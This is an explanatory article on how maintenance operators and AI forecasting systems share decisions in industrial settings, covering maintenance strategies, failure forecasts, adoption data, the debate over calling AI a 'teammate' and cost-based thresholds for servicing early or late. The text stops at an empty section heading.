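# Human-Autonomy Teaming in Industrial Maintenance: How Operators and AI Systems Share Decisions

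## How does an AI system come to advise on maintenance?

Industrial maintenance includes inspecting machines, lubricating them, replacing worn parts and repairing breakdowns. The person who decides when to do each job has traditionally relied on experience or the manufacturer's handbook, or has acted once the machine stopped. Some factories, ships and vehicle fleets now also have software that reads sensors on the machine, forecasts problems and advises servicing it earlier or later than planned. A person usually accepts or rejects the advice. Researchers call this arrangement human-autonomy teaming, in which a person and a partly self-directed system depend on each other to reach a common goal. The operator is whoever makes the maintenance decision, whether a technician, planner or engineer.

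The software belongs to what engineers call Industry 4.0, the fourth industrial revolution after steam, electricity and computing. Ramzan and Reforgiato Recupero (2025), in *A Literature Review on Enhancing Predictive Maintenance in Smart Manufacturing Industries*, define it by automation, interconnected devices and advanced analytics, which manufacturers use to raise efficiency and cut costs. Industry 5.0, a term that Khanna, Kumari and Karim (2024), in *Human-Centric PHM in the Era of Industry 5.0*, trace to the European Commission, keeps the technology and adds the well-being of workers, sustainability and resilience as goals. (PHM is prognostics and health management, the engineering of failure forecasts.)

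Engineers also number the generations of industrial workers. Operator 1.0 worked by hand with some mechanical tools, Operator 2.0 used computers, and Operator 3.0 worked alongside robots. Operator 4.0 gets help from machines only when the job requires it. That help may be physical, sensory or mental, and advice on when to service a machine is mental help. Operator 4.0 is more a design vision than a description of existing workplaces.

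### Four ways to time a service

Suppose a ship's engine is due for service every 100 running hours. The figures in this example are invented, but experiments on maintenance advice have also used ships.

The crew could ignore the interval and repair the engine when it stops, which is called reactive maintenance, or run-to-failure. *Digitalization-Based Predictive Maintenance Systems, Internet of Things Sensor Networks* (2026), a study of Slovak car-industry firms, lists it as suitable for equipment whose failure hardly disturbs production. Elsewhere it brings unplanned stops, large stocks of spare parts and rushed repairs that can endanger the people doing them, so it is a poor choice for a ship's engine at sea.

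In preventive maintenance, crews service an engine at a fixed interval, whatever its condition. The interval can be set by running hours, such as a service at 100 hours, or by the calendar, such as an overhaul every January. Planners like fixed intervals because they know in advance when work is due. But the same interval has to suit engines that have had hard use and those that have had light use, so crews throw away parts with plenty of life left. Taking a healthy engine apart can also introduce a fault.

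In condition-based maintenance, the crew services the engine when its vibration or oil temperature passes a limit. This ties the work to the engine's actual state, but a reading over the limit shows only that something is wrong now. It doesn't show whether the engine will run for another five hours or fifty.

Predictive maintenance adds a forecast. *The Bridge Between Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Maintenance in Industry 4.0* (Arez, Navas and Gaspar, 2026) cites the European standard EN 13306, which defines predictive maintenance as repeatedly assessing a machine's condition to predict its degradation and find the best time to intervene. For the ship's engine, that might be hour 70 or hour 130.

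The line between condition-based and predictive maintenance is unclear. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a chapter of *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses "condition-based" as another name for predictive maintenance, while the Slovak study classes condition-based maintenance as preventive. The difference matters when counting how many users each type has.

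### From the sensor to the work order

The advice starts with sensors that record the engine's vibration, temperature, pressure and sound. Software corrects for noise and gaps in the signals and combines them. Temperature and sound together, for instance, can help distinguish harmless variation from the start of a failure.

The cleaned data go into a model, a program that engineers have fitted to past records. Models do three jobs. Anomaly detection picks out behaviour that departs from the engine's normal pattern. Fault diagnosis matches that behaviour to a cause, such as a worn bearing or a misaligned shaft. The third job is estimating remaining useful life, the running time left before a component fails or stops meeting its requirements. The OECD notes that steel industry engineers have trained models to predict bearing wear in casting machines from vibration and sound.

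If a component will fail at hour T and the engine is now at hour t, its remaining useful life is T − t. Nobody knows T in advance, so a model estimates the remaining life, with some error. If the engine is at hour 60 and the model estimates 25 hours of remaining life, failure is expected at around hour 85, well before the service planned for hour 100. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 hours, the chance of failure before hour 100 is about 93%. Servicing at hour 85 would still leave about a 50% chance of an earlier failure. Servicing at hour 70 reduces that chance to about 6%, which is why a system might propose it.

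If the same engine has had lighter use, the model might estimate at hour 60 that it has 100 hours left, with a standard deviation of 15. Failure would then be expected around hour 160, with only about a 2% chance of it happening before hour 130. A system might propose moving the service from hour 100 to hour 130. How much risk to accept for those 30 hours depends on the costs of early and late maintenance.

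All this assumes that the model's errors are well understood, and often they are not. To learn to recognize approaching failure, a model needs records of machines that ran until they failed, but good maintenance prevents those failures. Ramzan and Reforgiato Recupero give the example of aviation, where frequent preventive servicing leaves few such records. A model trained on one type of machine or pattern of use may also do badly on another.

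The operator receives the estimate as either an alert or a proposal. An alert warns that the risk of failure is high and leaves the operator to decide what to do. On reading one at hour 60, the chief engineer might inspect the engine, reduce its load, order a part, service it at once or wait for a second reading. A proposal recommends changing the maintenance date, for example from hour 100 to hour 70. Because it is more specific, it saves the operator some work, but it also includes the system's judgment about how to respond to the risk.

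Another difference is that an alert can only prompt earlier service, while a proposal can also advise postponing it. In the easy-life case, the risk before hour 100 is close to nil, so a system that only issues alerts raises none, and the service goes ahead at hour 100 as planned. An operator who receives proposals therefore has to judge advice to postpone service as well as advice to advance it, and the consequences of following bad advice are quite different in the two cases.

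The operator then checks whether the timing is practical. The ship may be at sea without the necessary part, 18 running hours from the next port. Waiting for port would mean servicing at hour 78, and on the figures above, the chance of a failure before then is about 24%, compared with 6% at hour 70. The chief engineer may still prefer to wait and run the engine gently, because having it dismantled in bad weather is also dangerous. In a factory, the same check would cover the technicians' workload and the production schedule. An early forecast helps most when it leaves time for these arrangements. *AI emerges as maintenance tool*, from the Royal Institution of Naval Architects, describes the hope of diagnosing the part early, finding a replacement, and scheduling the repair for a stop the ship was already going to make.

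The system and the operator work from different information. The system has a continuous record of the engine's signals, possibly alongside records from many similar engines, and can detect a slow drift that no person on watch would notice. The operator knows what is happening around the engine. Khanna and colleagues mention production load, environmental conditions and other maintenance work as influences on a machine's health that people can consider but algorithms might overlook. A technician may remember that a colleague replaced a sensor yesterday, which would explain a sudden jump in the readings. Some of this knowledge could go into the model if somebody recorded it in a usable form. Until then, an operator who rejects a proposal may have a good reason that isn't in the data, or may just dislike the system, and an observer can't tell which.

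If the operator accepts, the new date goes into the maintenance management system (often called a CMMS), the software that holds planned dates and work orders. This software predates the AI that now feeds it. It issues a work order stating the job, the parts and the date, and a technician does the work and records what they found. Some systems could issue the work order without approval, and AI agents that act on their own make that easier, but here a person must still accept the new date first.

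The result is hard to interpret. If the crew services the engine at hour 70 and it runs well afterwards, the service may have prevented a failure at hour 85, or the engine may have been fine all along. Only inspecting the old part can help to tell which, and the finding improves later forecasts only if the technician records it.

### Who takes the decision

Who makes maintenance decisions varies from one workplace to another. A technician at the machine may decide whether a strange vibration justifies stopping it. In a larger factory, a planner typically fits the job into the week's schedule, and a maintenance engineer judges whether the forecast makes technical sense. On a ship, the chief engineer runs the engine room, while a fleet manager ashore weighs the vessel's needs against those of other ships and the budget. Each organisation has decision rights, which are its rules on who may propose,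 approve, override or carry out a maintenance decision. The same proposal can therefore reach people who know very different things. For example, the fleet manager may never have heard the engine, and the technician may not know that the ship is about to change its route.

Maintenance teams are also changing. *Digitalization-Based Predictive Maintenance Systems, Internet of Things Sensor Networks* describes teams adding data analysts and engineers who can interpret large volumes of condition data.

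### How common is it?

AI is less common in predictive maintenance than the volume of writing about it would suggest. According to the OECD, 10.6% of EU manufacturers with ten or more employees used any kind of AI in 2024. About a quarter of those, or 2.8% of all manufacturers in that group, used it in production processes, a category that combines predictive maintenance with quality control and autonomous robots. At most 2.8% therefore reported using AI for predictive maintenance. The OECD asks for more detailed surveys because existing ones do not separate these uses. The share using AI in production processes was well above average in oil refining and related fuel industries (10.7%) and in pharmaceuticals (7.6%).

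The 2024 figures are probably low by now. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) cites data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showing that AI use across all sectors rose from 13.5% of firms in 2024 to about 20% in 2025. If AI use in production grew at the same pace, it would have risen from 2.8% to roughly 4%, but no published figure confirms that.

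Many firms monitor their machines without anything they would call AI. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things in enterprises* reports that in 2021, 29% of EU firms used connected devices and 24% of those used them for condition-based maintenance, which works out at about 7% of all firms. The same calculation gives about 21% for large firms and 6% for small ones. NIST, the US standards agency, instead measured how maintenance was divided by type. Its survey of manufacturers, with data for 2016, found that on average 17.3% of maintenance was predictive, 31.8% preventive and 45.7% reactive.

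Vendors' surveys show higher adoption than the official figures. Tarre (2026), in *UK manufacturers boost predictive maintenance to 22%*, reports a rise from 9% to 22% in a survey published by Fluke, a maker of test instruments. The rise may well reflect a real trend, but ReliaMag's trade guide *Predictive Maintenance Adoption Rates* warns that a plant that took two vibration readings last quarter can tick the same box as one with continuous monitoring and a predictive model. The official figures, though coarse, are the safer guide.

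Uptake has been slow partly because sensors, computing and refitting old machines are expensive. The OECD expects the investment to pay off mainly where equipment is costly or runs around the clock, as in a steel rolling mill. A textile firm with simple spinning machines may do better to repair them when they break.

Arez and colleagues reviewed 123 studies in this field from 2014 to April 2024 and found that most relied on standardised datasets instead of data from working plants. Nearly half the studies (48%) belonged to no particular industry, which the reviewers attributed to the use of public benchmark data. One popular dataset, C-MAPSS, contains histories of simulated jet engines run to failure. Shared data allow methods to be compared fairly, but simulations like these leave out practical problems such as spare-parts shortages and unlogged repairs. The review covered only open-access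 papers and no work after April 2024, but Ramzan and Reforgiato Recupero, whose search ran to February 2025, also found too little validation on real-world data.

Over 90% of the studies that Arez and colleagues reviewed reported only technical scores, and fewer than 5% aimed at a practical result such as shorter repairs. The most common score was accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct. Accuracy can be misleading when failures are rare. If 10 readings in 1,000 precede a failure, a model that never raises an alert is right 99% of the time. Many researchers therefore add precision, the share of predicted faults that were real, and recall, the share of real faults that the model caught. These are better measures, but they cover only the forecast. A good score on a dataset doesn't show whether a chief engineer would choose a better maintenance date with the forecast than without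 it.

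## Is such a system a teammate or a tool?

A good forecast is useful only if the operator acts on it sensibly, so some researchers study the operator and the software together as a team. Others object that software cannot belong to a team and that calling it a teammate misleads its users. The dispute is partly about terminology, but the choice of term also affects what engineers build and what operators expect from the software.

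### What counts as a team?

The psychologist Tom O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 studies of human-autonomy teams. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill lists the conditions a team had to meet for a study to qualify. The team includes at least one person and at least one autonomous agent, a computer-based system with some power to act on its own. Their work is interdependent, so what each does, and how it turns out, depends on the other. Each has a distinct role, and they share a goal. People also have to recognise the agent as a member of the team.

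Recognition is an odd condition because it depends on the people rather than the software. If two factories install the same scheduling program, and planners see it as a colleague in one but as a tool in the other, only the first factory has a human-autonomy team. O'Neill concedes that the studies didn't always make clear how participants saw the agent.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report on military uses of AI, defines a team more loosely, as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. It then adds that the AI system must be interdependent with the people and have some autonomy in its work. A soldier may rely heavily on a helmet or a map, but neither is interdependent with the soldier, so the report counts both as tools.

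Sources differ on how much agency a system needs to count as a teammate. O'Neill's slides require only "a degree" of agency. McNeese, who co-wrote the review those slides present, also presents it in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, but requires a "significant" degree. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, instead separate automation from autonomy. Automation does a set job under conditions its designers foresaw, while autonomy can adapt to conditions they didn't foresee and direct its own actions towards a goal. Their example is a pilot who treats the autopilot as part of the plane's controls but would recoil at replacing a trusted wingman with an autonomous drone. They accept, however, that the distinction depends on who is judging.

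In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field and found no consistent definition or terminology. They also criticise O'Neill's review for relying on levels of automation, which rank how much of a task the machine takes over. In their view, this approach puts the technology first and neglects the mutual support that makes a group a team.

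### Observable, predictable and directable

A system can meet all these conditions and still be hard to work with. *Humans and cyber-physical systems as teammates?* (Bocklisch and Huchler, 2023) cites Johnson and Bradshaw's requirements that a team partner's behaviour be observable, predictable and directable. The earlier example of a ship's engine due for service at hour 100 shows what each requirement would mean in maintenance.

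Observability means that the operator can see the system's state and what it is doing. Suppose a temperature sensor failed yesterday, and the proposal to service the engine at hour 70 now depends on vibration data alone. The chief engineer can give the proposal less weight if the screen shows this, but has no reason to doubt it if the screen shows only the new service time.

Predictability means the operator can anticipate what the system will do. A planner who can count on at least 20 running hours' notice has time to find a part and a technician. But if the proposed maintenance time jumps from hour 70 to hour 90 and back to hour 75 in one afternoon, the planner will probably learn to wait for it to settle and lose much of the benefit of an early warning. A forecast should change when the engine's condition changes, but it becomes unpredictable if the operator can't tell what sort of change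 would move it.

Directability means that the operator can change what the system does. The chief engineer might enter that the ship won't reach port until hour 78, and the scheduler would then estimate the risk of waiting that long at full load and at reduced load. If the interface has only "accept" and "reject" buttons, the chief engineer can block a bad proposal but can't improve it.

These requirements also apply to the people. Software can't account for a repair nobody logged, and it can't forecast well for a crew that accepts every proposal but does the work whenever it is convenient.

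### Kinds and levels of cooperation

Researchers in France who study human-machine cooperation in industry often use two older schemes. One, which Schmidt published in 1991, sorts cooperation by purpose. In augmentative cooperation, partners with the same skills share a load that is too big for one of them. For example, software might read vibration traces from 200 pumps when a technician could read them but doesn't have the time. In debative cooperation, partners compare their views to catch mistakes, as when the chief engineer thinks hour 100 is fine and the scheduler proposes hour 70. In integrative cooperation, partners contribute different skills or information.

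Advice on maintenance dates is mainly integrative and debative: the system supplies an analysis that the operator could not easily do, and the operator checks the result. These purposes partly conflict, because the further the analysis goes beyond what the operator could do alone, the less basis the operator has for checking it. A chief engineer can easily check whether the ship will be in port at hour 78, but can't confirm by ear a slow drift in vibration that the model found in three weeks of data. Opening up the engine might settle the matter, but that is the work the crew was trying to time well. So requiring a person to approve every proposal may be a weaker check than it appears.

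The other scheme, which Hoc published in 2001, has three levels. Cooperation in action deals with conflicts as they come up, such as a technician starting a pump that the system is about to stop. Cooperation in planning means maintaining a common goal, a common plan and a division of the work. At the third level, meta-cooperation, the partners build a common way of communicating and an understanding of each other's abilities, which make the other two levels easier.

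A proposal to move a service from hour 100 to hour 70 calls for cooperation in planning. The operator usually has hours or days to question the proposal, ask a colleague or inspect the engine. An alert that a bearing is overheating right now calls for cooperation in action. Some prominent experiments use fast tasks such as controlling drones, so their results may not apply to decisions that can wait until the next day.

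### Shared mental models

Hoc's meta-cooperation is close to what team researchers call a shared mental model. The National Academies define this as a consistent understanding among teammates of how things work. It covers the equipment, the task, the way the team works together, and the teammates' own knowledge and skills. On the ship, that might include how the engine's bearings wear, how far away the next port is, who has to approve a new date, and that the model has never had data from an engine running on this fuel.

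Software doesn't have a mental model in the ordinary sense, so engineers have to build something that serves the same purpose. In *Towards a Reference Software Architecture for Human-AI Teaming in Smart Manufacturing*, Haindl, Khan and colleagues (2022) propose a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. It would hold part geometry, work steps and safety guidelines. The software would update the graph during the work and ask the operator when something was ambiguous. Their example is workers clamping heavy parts into milling machines. The design was preliminary, with tests at three companies still to come.

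Bocklisch and Huchler add that the software's representation should stay close to expert knowledge. Otherwise it may contain patterns from the sensor data that mean nothing to the people who have to act on them. That seems right for explaining a proposal, but engineers who applied it too strictly would lose some of the model's value, because a drift that no expert has a name for may still be the first sign of a failure.

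The National Academies report that both the similarity and the accuracy of teammates' models contribute to good performance. If a sensor is faulty but the software and the operator both treat it as working, their models agree but are wrong.

The report also describes an experiment in which two people and a synthetic teammate controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could communicate in restricted English, but it didn't anticipate what information the others needed, so they had to ask for it, which caused delays. The people then also stopped anticipating what others needed, and coordination broke down across the whole team. The maintenance equivalent would be a scheduler that has a bearing's six-week delivery time on file but displays it only when somebody looks it up.

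### The case for "teammate"

The National Academies committee makes a detailed case for the word. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A team is a group of interdependent members who have their own roles and a common goal. The members needn't all be human, and military units have long worked with animals.
2. An AI system can take on a role and be interdependent with people.
3. Teamwork can produce better results than individuals working independently, because teammates adapt to changing demands and back each other up.
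4. The more capable a machine becomes, the more coordination it needs.

Designers should therefore treat capable AI systems as teammates, and draw on the decades of research into how human teams succeed.

Some software could fit this definition of a team, but the claim about better results has weaker support. The committee expects human-AI teams to outperform people or AI alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. It also lists as an open question whether models of human teamwork suit human-AI teams. O'Neill reports that human-autonomy teams have tended to perform worse than all-human ones. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the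 two working alone. These findings are general, and maintenance may differ.

McNeese blames the poor results mainly on designers who haven't given AI agents teamwork skills. If McNeese is right, the results are a reason to take teamwork more seriously. O'Neill found that training people and agents to work as a team produced consistent improvements. This is probably the best evidence for the committee's approach, though it supports using the methods of team research more than it supports calling AI systems teammates.

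### The objections

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would rather call these systems "supertools", "active appliances" or "tele-bots", all devices under human control. He argues in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from *Human-Centered AI*, that computers are never legally or morally responsible. Neil Armstrong had plenty of automation when landing on the Moon, but he was in charge, and the Lunar Module was not a partner. Likewise, if a chief engineer postpones a service on an AI scheduler's advice and the engine fails, nobody can hold the scheduler responsible.

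A related objection is that the software has no stake in the goal. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. A scheduler loses nothing if the engine stops in a storm. It calculates the date that scores best on a measure that someone at the vendor or the shipping company chose. If the company chose to minimise spending on parts, but the chief engineer mainly wants to avoid losing power at sea, the scheduler and the engineer don't really share a goal, even though both are supposedly looking for the best maintenance date. This may be the most serious objection for maintenance, because the operator might never see the setting that causes the conflict.

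The word may also create false expectations. Shneiderman quotes Groom and Nass's warning that people react badly when a robot "teammate" fails to fill a human role. There is an opposite risk, too, that people will trust the system before it has earned it. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, ran an experiment with 56 people and found that telling participants they were interdependent with a computer was enough to make them feel part of a team with it. A factory manager could create the same feeling with a sentence at a staff meeting, however unreliable the software was. (Matching trust to reliability is a separate problem.)

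Shneiderman's last worry is that engineers who have a human teammate in mind may copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. He describes a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages about what its camera showed, when the video would have given them more information faster. A maintenance system that sends a conversational message about a bearing, instead of plotting its vibration over the past month, would have the same flaw.

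### The replies

Defenders of the term "teammate" answer that it doesn't mean human, equal or in charge. The National Academies treat control as separate from membership, and report general agreement that a person should lead the team. A search-and-rescue dog can be part of a team even though nobody would hold it legally responsible for a failed search. McNeese adds that software can behave differently from a human teammate without being a tool, and that only some AI needs to understand teamwork.

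The comparison with dogs answers the objection about responsibility fairly well. It answers the objection about having a stake less well, because a dog at least wants its reward and its handler's approval, while a scheduler only optimizes the measure somebody gave it.

Bocklisch and Huchler take a more modest view, treating teaming as a design metaphor for deciding what to build in manufacturing. Of the five features of human teams they consider, two seem especially useful to them: complementarity, where each partner's strengths make up for the other's gaps, and shared knowledge and goals. They think bounded autonomy, or freedom to act within limits, can come later. They reject mutual trust and benevolence because a machine can neither trust nor wish anyone well. They argue that an operator who trusts a scheduler is really trusting the people and institutions behind it.

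One of Bocklisch and Huchler's examples is a robot for wiring control cabinets, which researchers followed for three years. The developers began by imitating how people do the wiring, which led them towards full automation. The result was too complex to work well. Workers stood waiting and had to step in whenever the robot made a mistake, and their skills declined. After several failed corrections, the project turned to a design that would complement the workers' skills, which Bocklisch and Huchler describe as a "supertool" workplace.

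That is Shneiderman's own term, used in a paper that defends the idea of teaming. In practice, the two sides recommend much the same thing: have the machine do what people can't do well, keep people in control, and don't make the machine imitate people for its own sake. Shneiderman doesn't even mind if users call their computers teammates. The two sides still disagree about which word is more likely to lead engineers to a good design. An experiment could test that by giving design teams the same brief with one word or the other, but both sides argue mostly from examples.

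Some researchers avoid both "teammate" and "tool". *The machine as a partner*, a paper on designing such systems, prefers "partner", arguing that a teammate belongs to the team while a partner only joins it in a common activity. Bruni and colleagues, who build human-machine systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and suggest "sidekick".

### Three maintenance systems

A fixed vibration alarm sounds when the reading passes a limit. The operator depends on it, but it depends on the operator only for upkeep and has no choice of action, so it is a tool by any of these definitions. It is also very predictable, probably more so than any AI system, which shows that a system can be easy to work with without being a teammate.

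If an engineer wires the same alarm to the engine's stop switch, the answer becomes less clear. In the scale that Gao and colleagues reproduce from O'Neill's review, a machine that acts first and then informs the operator has high autonomy. The National Academies also give automatic shutdown as an example of high autonomy. Yet Lyons and colleagues would still call this system automation because, although it can act on its own, it can't adapt to anything its designers didn't foresee.

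A scheduler that proposes maintenance dates is a borderline case. It has a distinct role, and the dependence runs both ways, because the operator uses its forecasts and those forecasts improve with the technicians' records. Its agency depends on who enters the date. If the chief engineer reads the proposal and types the date into the maintenance management system, the software has only made a suggestion, which counts as no autonomy on O'Neill's scale. If the chief engineer presses "accept" and the software enters the date, that counts as partial autonomy. This difference seems too small to decide whether the scheduler is a tool or a teammate. A harder question is whether the scheduler's measure of a good date matches the operator's goals.

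An agent that orders parts and books work is the strongest candidate for a teammate. It does part of a planner's job, technicians depend on its bookings, and it depends on them to do the repair. Its autonomy is high if it acts and then reports, but partial if it first gives the planner a day to object. It may even adapt when a supplier runs out of stock. But Shneiderman's objection about responsibility is also most pressing here, because somebody has to answer for the company money the agent spends and the people's time it commits.

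### What difference does the label make?

Calling the scheduler a teammate can change what people ask for when they buy or build one, though it doesn't give the scheduler any responsibility or change who has to approve its proposals. A buyer who thinks of it as a forecasting tool will probably ask how accurate it is and whether the display is clear, while one who thinks about teamwork is more likely to ask whether the operator can enter a port date or mark a sensor as faulty, and whether the technician's findings get back to the model. The questions about teamwork are good ones to ask about any scheduler, whether or not the buyer considers it a colleague.

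The same goes for training and testing. Operators can practise with the system, including on cases where its advice is wrong, instead of only reading the manual. The firm can then compare the dates operators choose when using the system with those each would choose alone. O'Neill also found that the quality of communication helped teams more consistently than its frequency, so adding messages to the screen may not help much.

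It is probably safer to tell staff what the system forecasts, what data it lacks and who makes the final decision than to call it a teammate or a tool. It is hard to say from this research how experienced maintenance staff would respond to the word "teammate". According to O'Neill, the reviewed studies took place in laboratories, where newly formed student teams did simulated tasks with limited consequences.

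## When is it best to bring maintenance forward or put it off?

Servicing a part early wastes some of its working life, and servicing it late risks a breakdown, so the best date depends on how serious each mistake would be as well as on the failure forecast. A single outcome can't show whether the decision was good. A crew that postpones a service at a 2% risk of engine failure and then loses the engine may have decided well and been unlucky.

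### A threshold for acting

In *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, Tan and Basten analyse a simple version of the problem. A machine earns *b* in every period it runs. At the start of each period, its owner sees *p*, the chance that it will fail in that period, and *p* only rises. The owner can pay *a* to prevent the failure or wait. If the machine fails, the owner loses *A*, which is larger than *a*.

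Compare acting now with acting one period later. If the owner waits, the machine survives with probability 1 − p and earns another b. With probability p it fails, and the owner loses A instead of paying a. Acting now is therefore better when

p × (A − a) > (1 − p) × b

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (A + b − a) > b, so the owner should act once p exceeds

p* = b / (A + b − a)

With a = b = 1, the threshold is 1/A. It is 0.25 if a failure costs 4, 0.10 if it costs 10 and 0.05 if it costs 20.

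Tan and Basten prove that looking only one period ahead gives the best policy here. Because p never falls, once one more period isn't worth the risk, no later period will be. The threshold doesn't depend on how fast the machine wears. A machine that wears quickly reaches 0.25 sooner than one that wears slowly, but the owner should stop both at 0.25.

A higher b raises the threshold, since a machine that earns more is worth running at a greater risk. In practice, such a machine usually also costs more when it breaks down, which pushes the threshold back down.

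The rule maximises the average result, which suits a factory with 200 similar pumps better than a ship with one engine. A cautious owner might accept a slightly worse average to avoid the worst outcomes. Baranowski and Bauer (2026), in *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty*, compared the two aims in an invented example with five machines. Minimising the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes, instead of the overall average, moved one machine's service forward by one period and left the other four dates unchanged. Caution might affect the schedule more with other numbers. Injuries are hard to express as part of A, so a firm may do better to set a fixed limit on p where people could get hurt.

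### When the machine goes back to work

Tan and Basten's model ends when the owner acts. No machine follows, so preventive maintenance gives up all future earnings, which makes waiting look valuable. A real engine keeps earning after its service. Servicing it early wastes the unused life of the old part and brings every later service forward.

The classic way to handle this is age replacement, in which technicians replace a part when it reaches age T or when it fails, whichever comes first. If each new part is as good as the last one was when new, the long-run cost per hour is the average cost of one part divided by its average time in service:

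C(T) = [A × F(T) + a × (1 − F(T))] / M(T)

Here a is the cost of a planned replacement and A is the cost of a replacement after failure. F(T) is the chance that a part fails before age T, and M(T) is the average time in service of all parts, whether they fail or reach T. A low T leads to very frequent planned replacements, while a high T leads to too many replacements after failure. The planner picks the T with the lowest C(T).

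Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, test maintenance rules on simulated parts that last 225 cycles on average, with a standard deviation of 40. If a planned replacement costs 1 and a failure costs 10, the formula gives a best replacement age of about 137 cycles for these parts, at a cost of 0.0082 per cycle. Running every part to failure would cost 0.044 per cycle, more than five times as much. If a failure costs only 2, the best replacement age rises to about 182 cycles.

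With the same figures, someone who knew every failure time in advance would replace each part just before it failed, at a cost of about 0.0044 per cycle. Forecasts could therefore save at most a little under half the cost of replacing parts at a well-chosen fixed age.

Replacing parts at a set age helps only if they wear out. If a part is as likely to fail in its first week as in its hundredth, a new one is no safer than the old one. The best replacement age also depends on the lifetimes that engineers assume. *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (2025) compares two models of how structures deteriorate, and the best replacement age is 45 years under one and 59 under the other.

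A fixed age makes no use of sensor data. Koutas and Straub bring in the forecast by comparing replacement now with replacement at the next opportunity, D hours away. If c is the long-run cost per hour, waiting saves c × D, because it moves all later replacements back by D hours. If p is the chance of failure before the next opportunity, it is better to replace now when, roughly,

p > c × D / (A − a)

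The full rule has another term, usually small, for the time lost when a part fails before the next opportunity. The rule is close to Tan and Basten's threshold, with c × D in place of b, but the two can give very different numbers. For the simulated parts, with an opportunity every 10 cycles and A = 10, the threshold is about 0.9%. Tan and Basten's formula gives 10% for the same a and A when b = 1. An operator who used 10% for machines that return to service would run them much too long.

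Some published rules make a similar mistake by using a / A as the threshold, which is also 10% here. They compare the cost of replacing now with the expected cost of a failure, as if waiting avoided the replacement, when it usually only delays it. In *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that the best threshold was below a / A at every cost ratio they tried.

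Koutas and Straub's rule, by contrast, tends to act a little early because it leaves out the value of waiting for a new forecast and deciding again. A firm could correct this by tuning the threshold on its own failure records. Tuning on a million simulated histories gave the best results, but tuning on only ten could make the rule much worse. Well-maintained plants have few failure records, so the untuned rule is probably safer for them.

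For the ship's engine, the best service date depends on how much a failure costs compared with a service. If a service costs 1 unit and is normally done every 100 hours, each hour of delay saves about 0.01 units. Postponing the lightly used engine's service from hour 100 to hour 130 therefore saves 0.3 units but carries a 2.3% chance of failure. The delay is worthwhile if a failure costs less than about 14 times as much as a service.

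The proposal was to service the engine at hour 70, when the risk of failure was about 6%, because it will probably fail around hour 85. If a failure costs 10 units, hour 70 is too late. Waiting from hour 60 to hour 70 saves 0.1 units of engine life but adds about 0.5 units of expected failure cost, so the crew should do the work at once, unless doing it at sea costs a lot more. Hour 70 is about right only if a failure costs somewhat less than twice as much as a service.

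An unplanned stop can also change the best date, because technicians can use it to work on a part that is worn but still running. *Condition-based maintenance at both scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2016) analyses a rule that has them replace the worn part only if the next planned stop is far enough away. If the ship's engine has stopped for another reason a day before port, the worn bearing can probably wait, but it may be better to replace it now if port is two weeks away.

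Planners often have to combine forecasts with limits on calendar age and usage. In Baranowski and Bauer's example, schedules that combined all three cost about 149 units on average, compared with 917 for a calendar rule, 1,132 for a forecast rule and 1,296 for a usage rule. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of combining them. The forecast rule used a trigger probability of 60%, which is far too high when failures are expensive, and none of the three simple rules took costs into account. With a lower threshold, the forecast rule might have come much closer to the combined schedules.

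### What does an alert mean?

All these rules need a value for p, but an alert doesn't provide one directly. Suppose a factory collects 1,000 machine-weeks of data, such as 20 weeks from each of 50 machines, and a failure is coming in 10 of those machine-weeks. Its detector catches 90% of the coming failures and flags 10% of the healthy machine-weeks.

| | Failure coming | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
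| Alert | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alert | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alerts are true, so the chance of a failure after an alert is about 8%. The operator needs this figure, which depends partly on how common failures are. It is easily confused with the 90% chance of an alert when a failure is coming.

An 8% risk may still justify acting. Take a = b = 1 again, and suppose a failure costs 20, which makes the threshold 5%. Acting on all 108 alerts prevents 9 failures and saves 19 units on each, or 171 in total. It gives up one period's earnings on 99 healthy machines, or 99 units, so acting is worthwhile. If a failure costs only 4, the threshold is 25%. Acting then saves 27 units and still gives up 99, so it is not worthwhile. Acting breaks even when a failure costs 12.

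Two operators using the same detector could both be right, even if one acts on every alert and the other rejects every alert, provided their machines cost different amounts to lose. How often operators comply with alerts therefore doesn't show how well they decide.

The calculation assumes, as Tan and Basten's model does, that the risk won't fall once it has risen. If false alerts usually clear by the next reading, the threshold understates the value of waiting for that reading. A cheap inspection may be better than either servicing the machine or ignoring the alert.

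In an older factory where 100 of the 1,000 machine-weeks precede a failure, the same detector would give 90 true alerts and 90 false ones, so the risk of failure after an alert would be 50%. To work out this risk, a buyer needs the factory's own failure rate as well as the vendor's detection and false-alarm rates.

When failures are rare, reducing false alerts helps more than catching the last few failures. In the original factory, a detector that caught all 10 failures would raise the share of alerts that are true only from 8% to 9%. One that still caught 9 but wrongly flagged only 1% of healthy weeks would raise it to about 48%. It would also remove most of the 11 false alerts that now come with each true one and may lead the crew to ignore true alerts. However, a stricter alarm limit usually misses more failures.

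If the detector gives no alert, the risk falls from 1% to about 0.1%. This may justify postponing a service, but only for the period the detector covers.

### Why isn't a single forecast enough?

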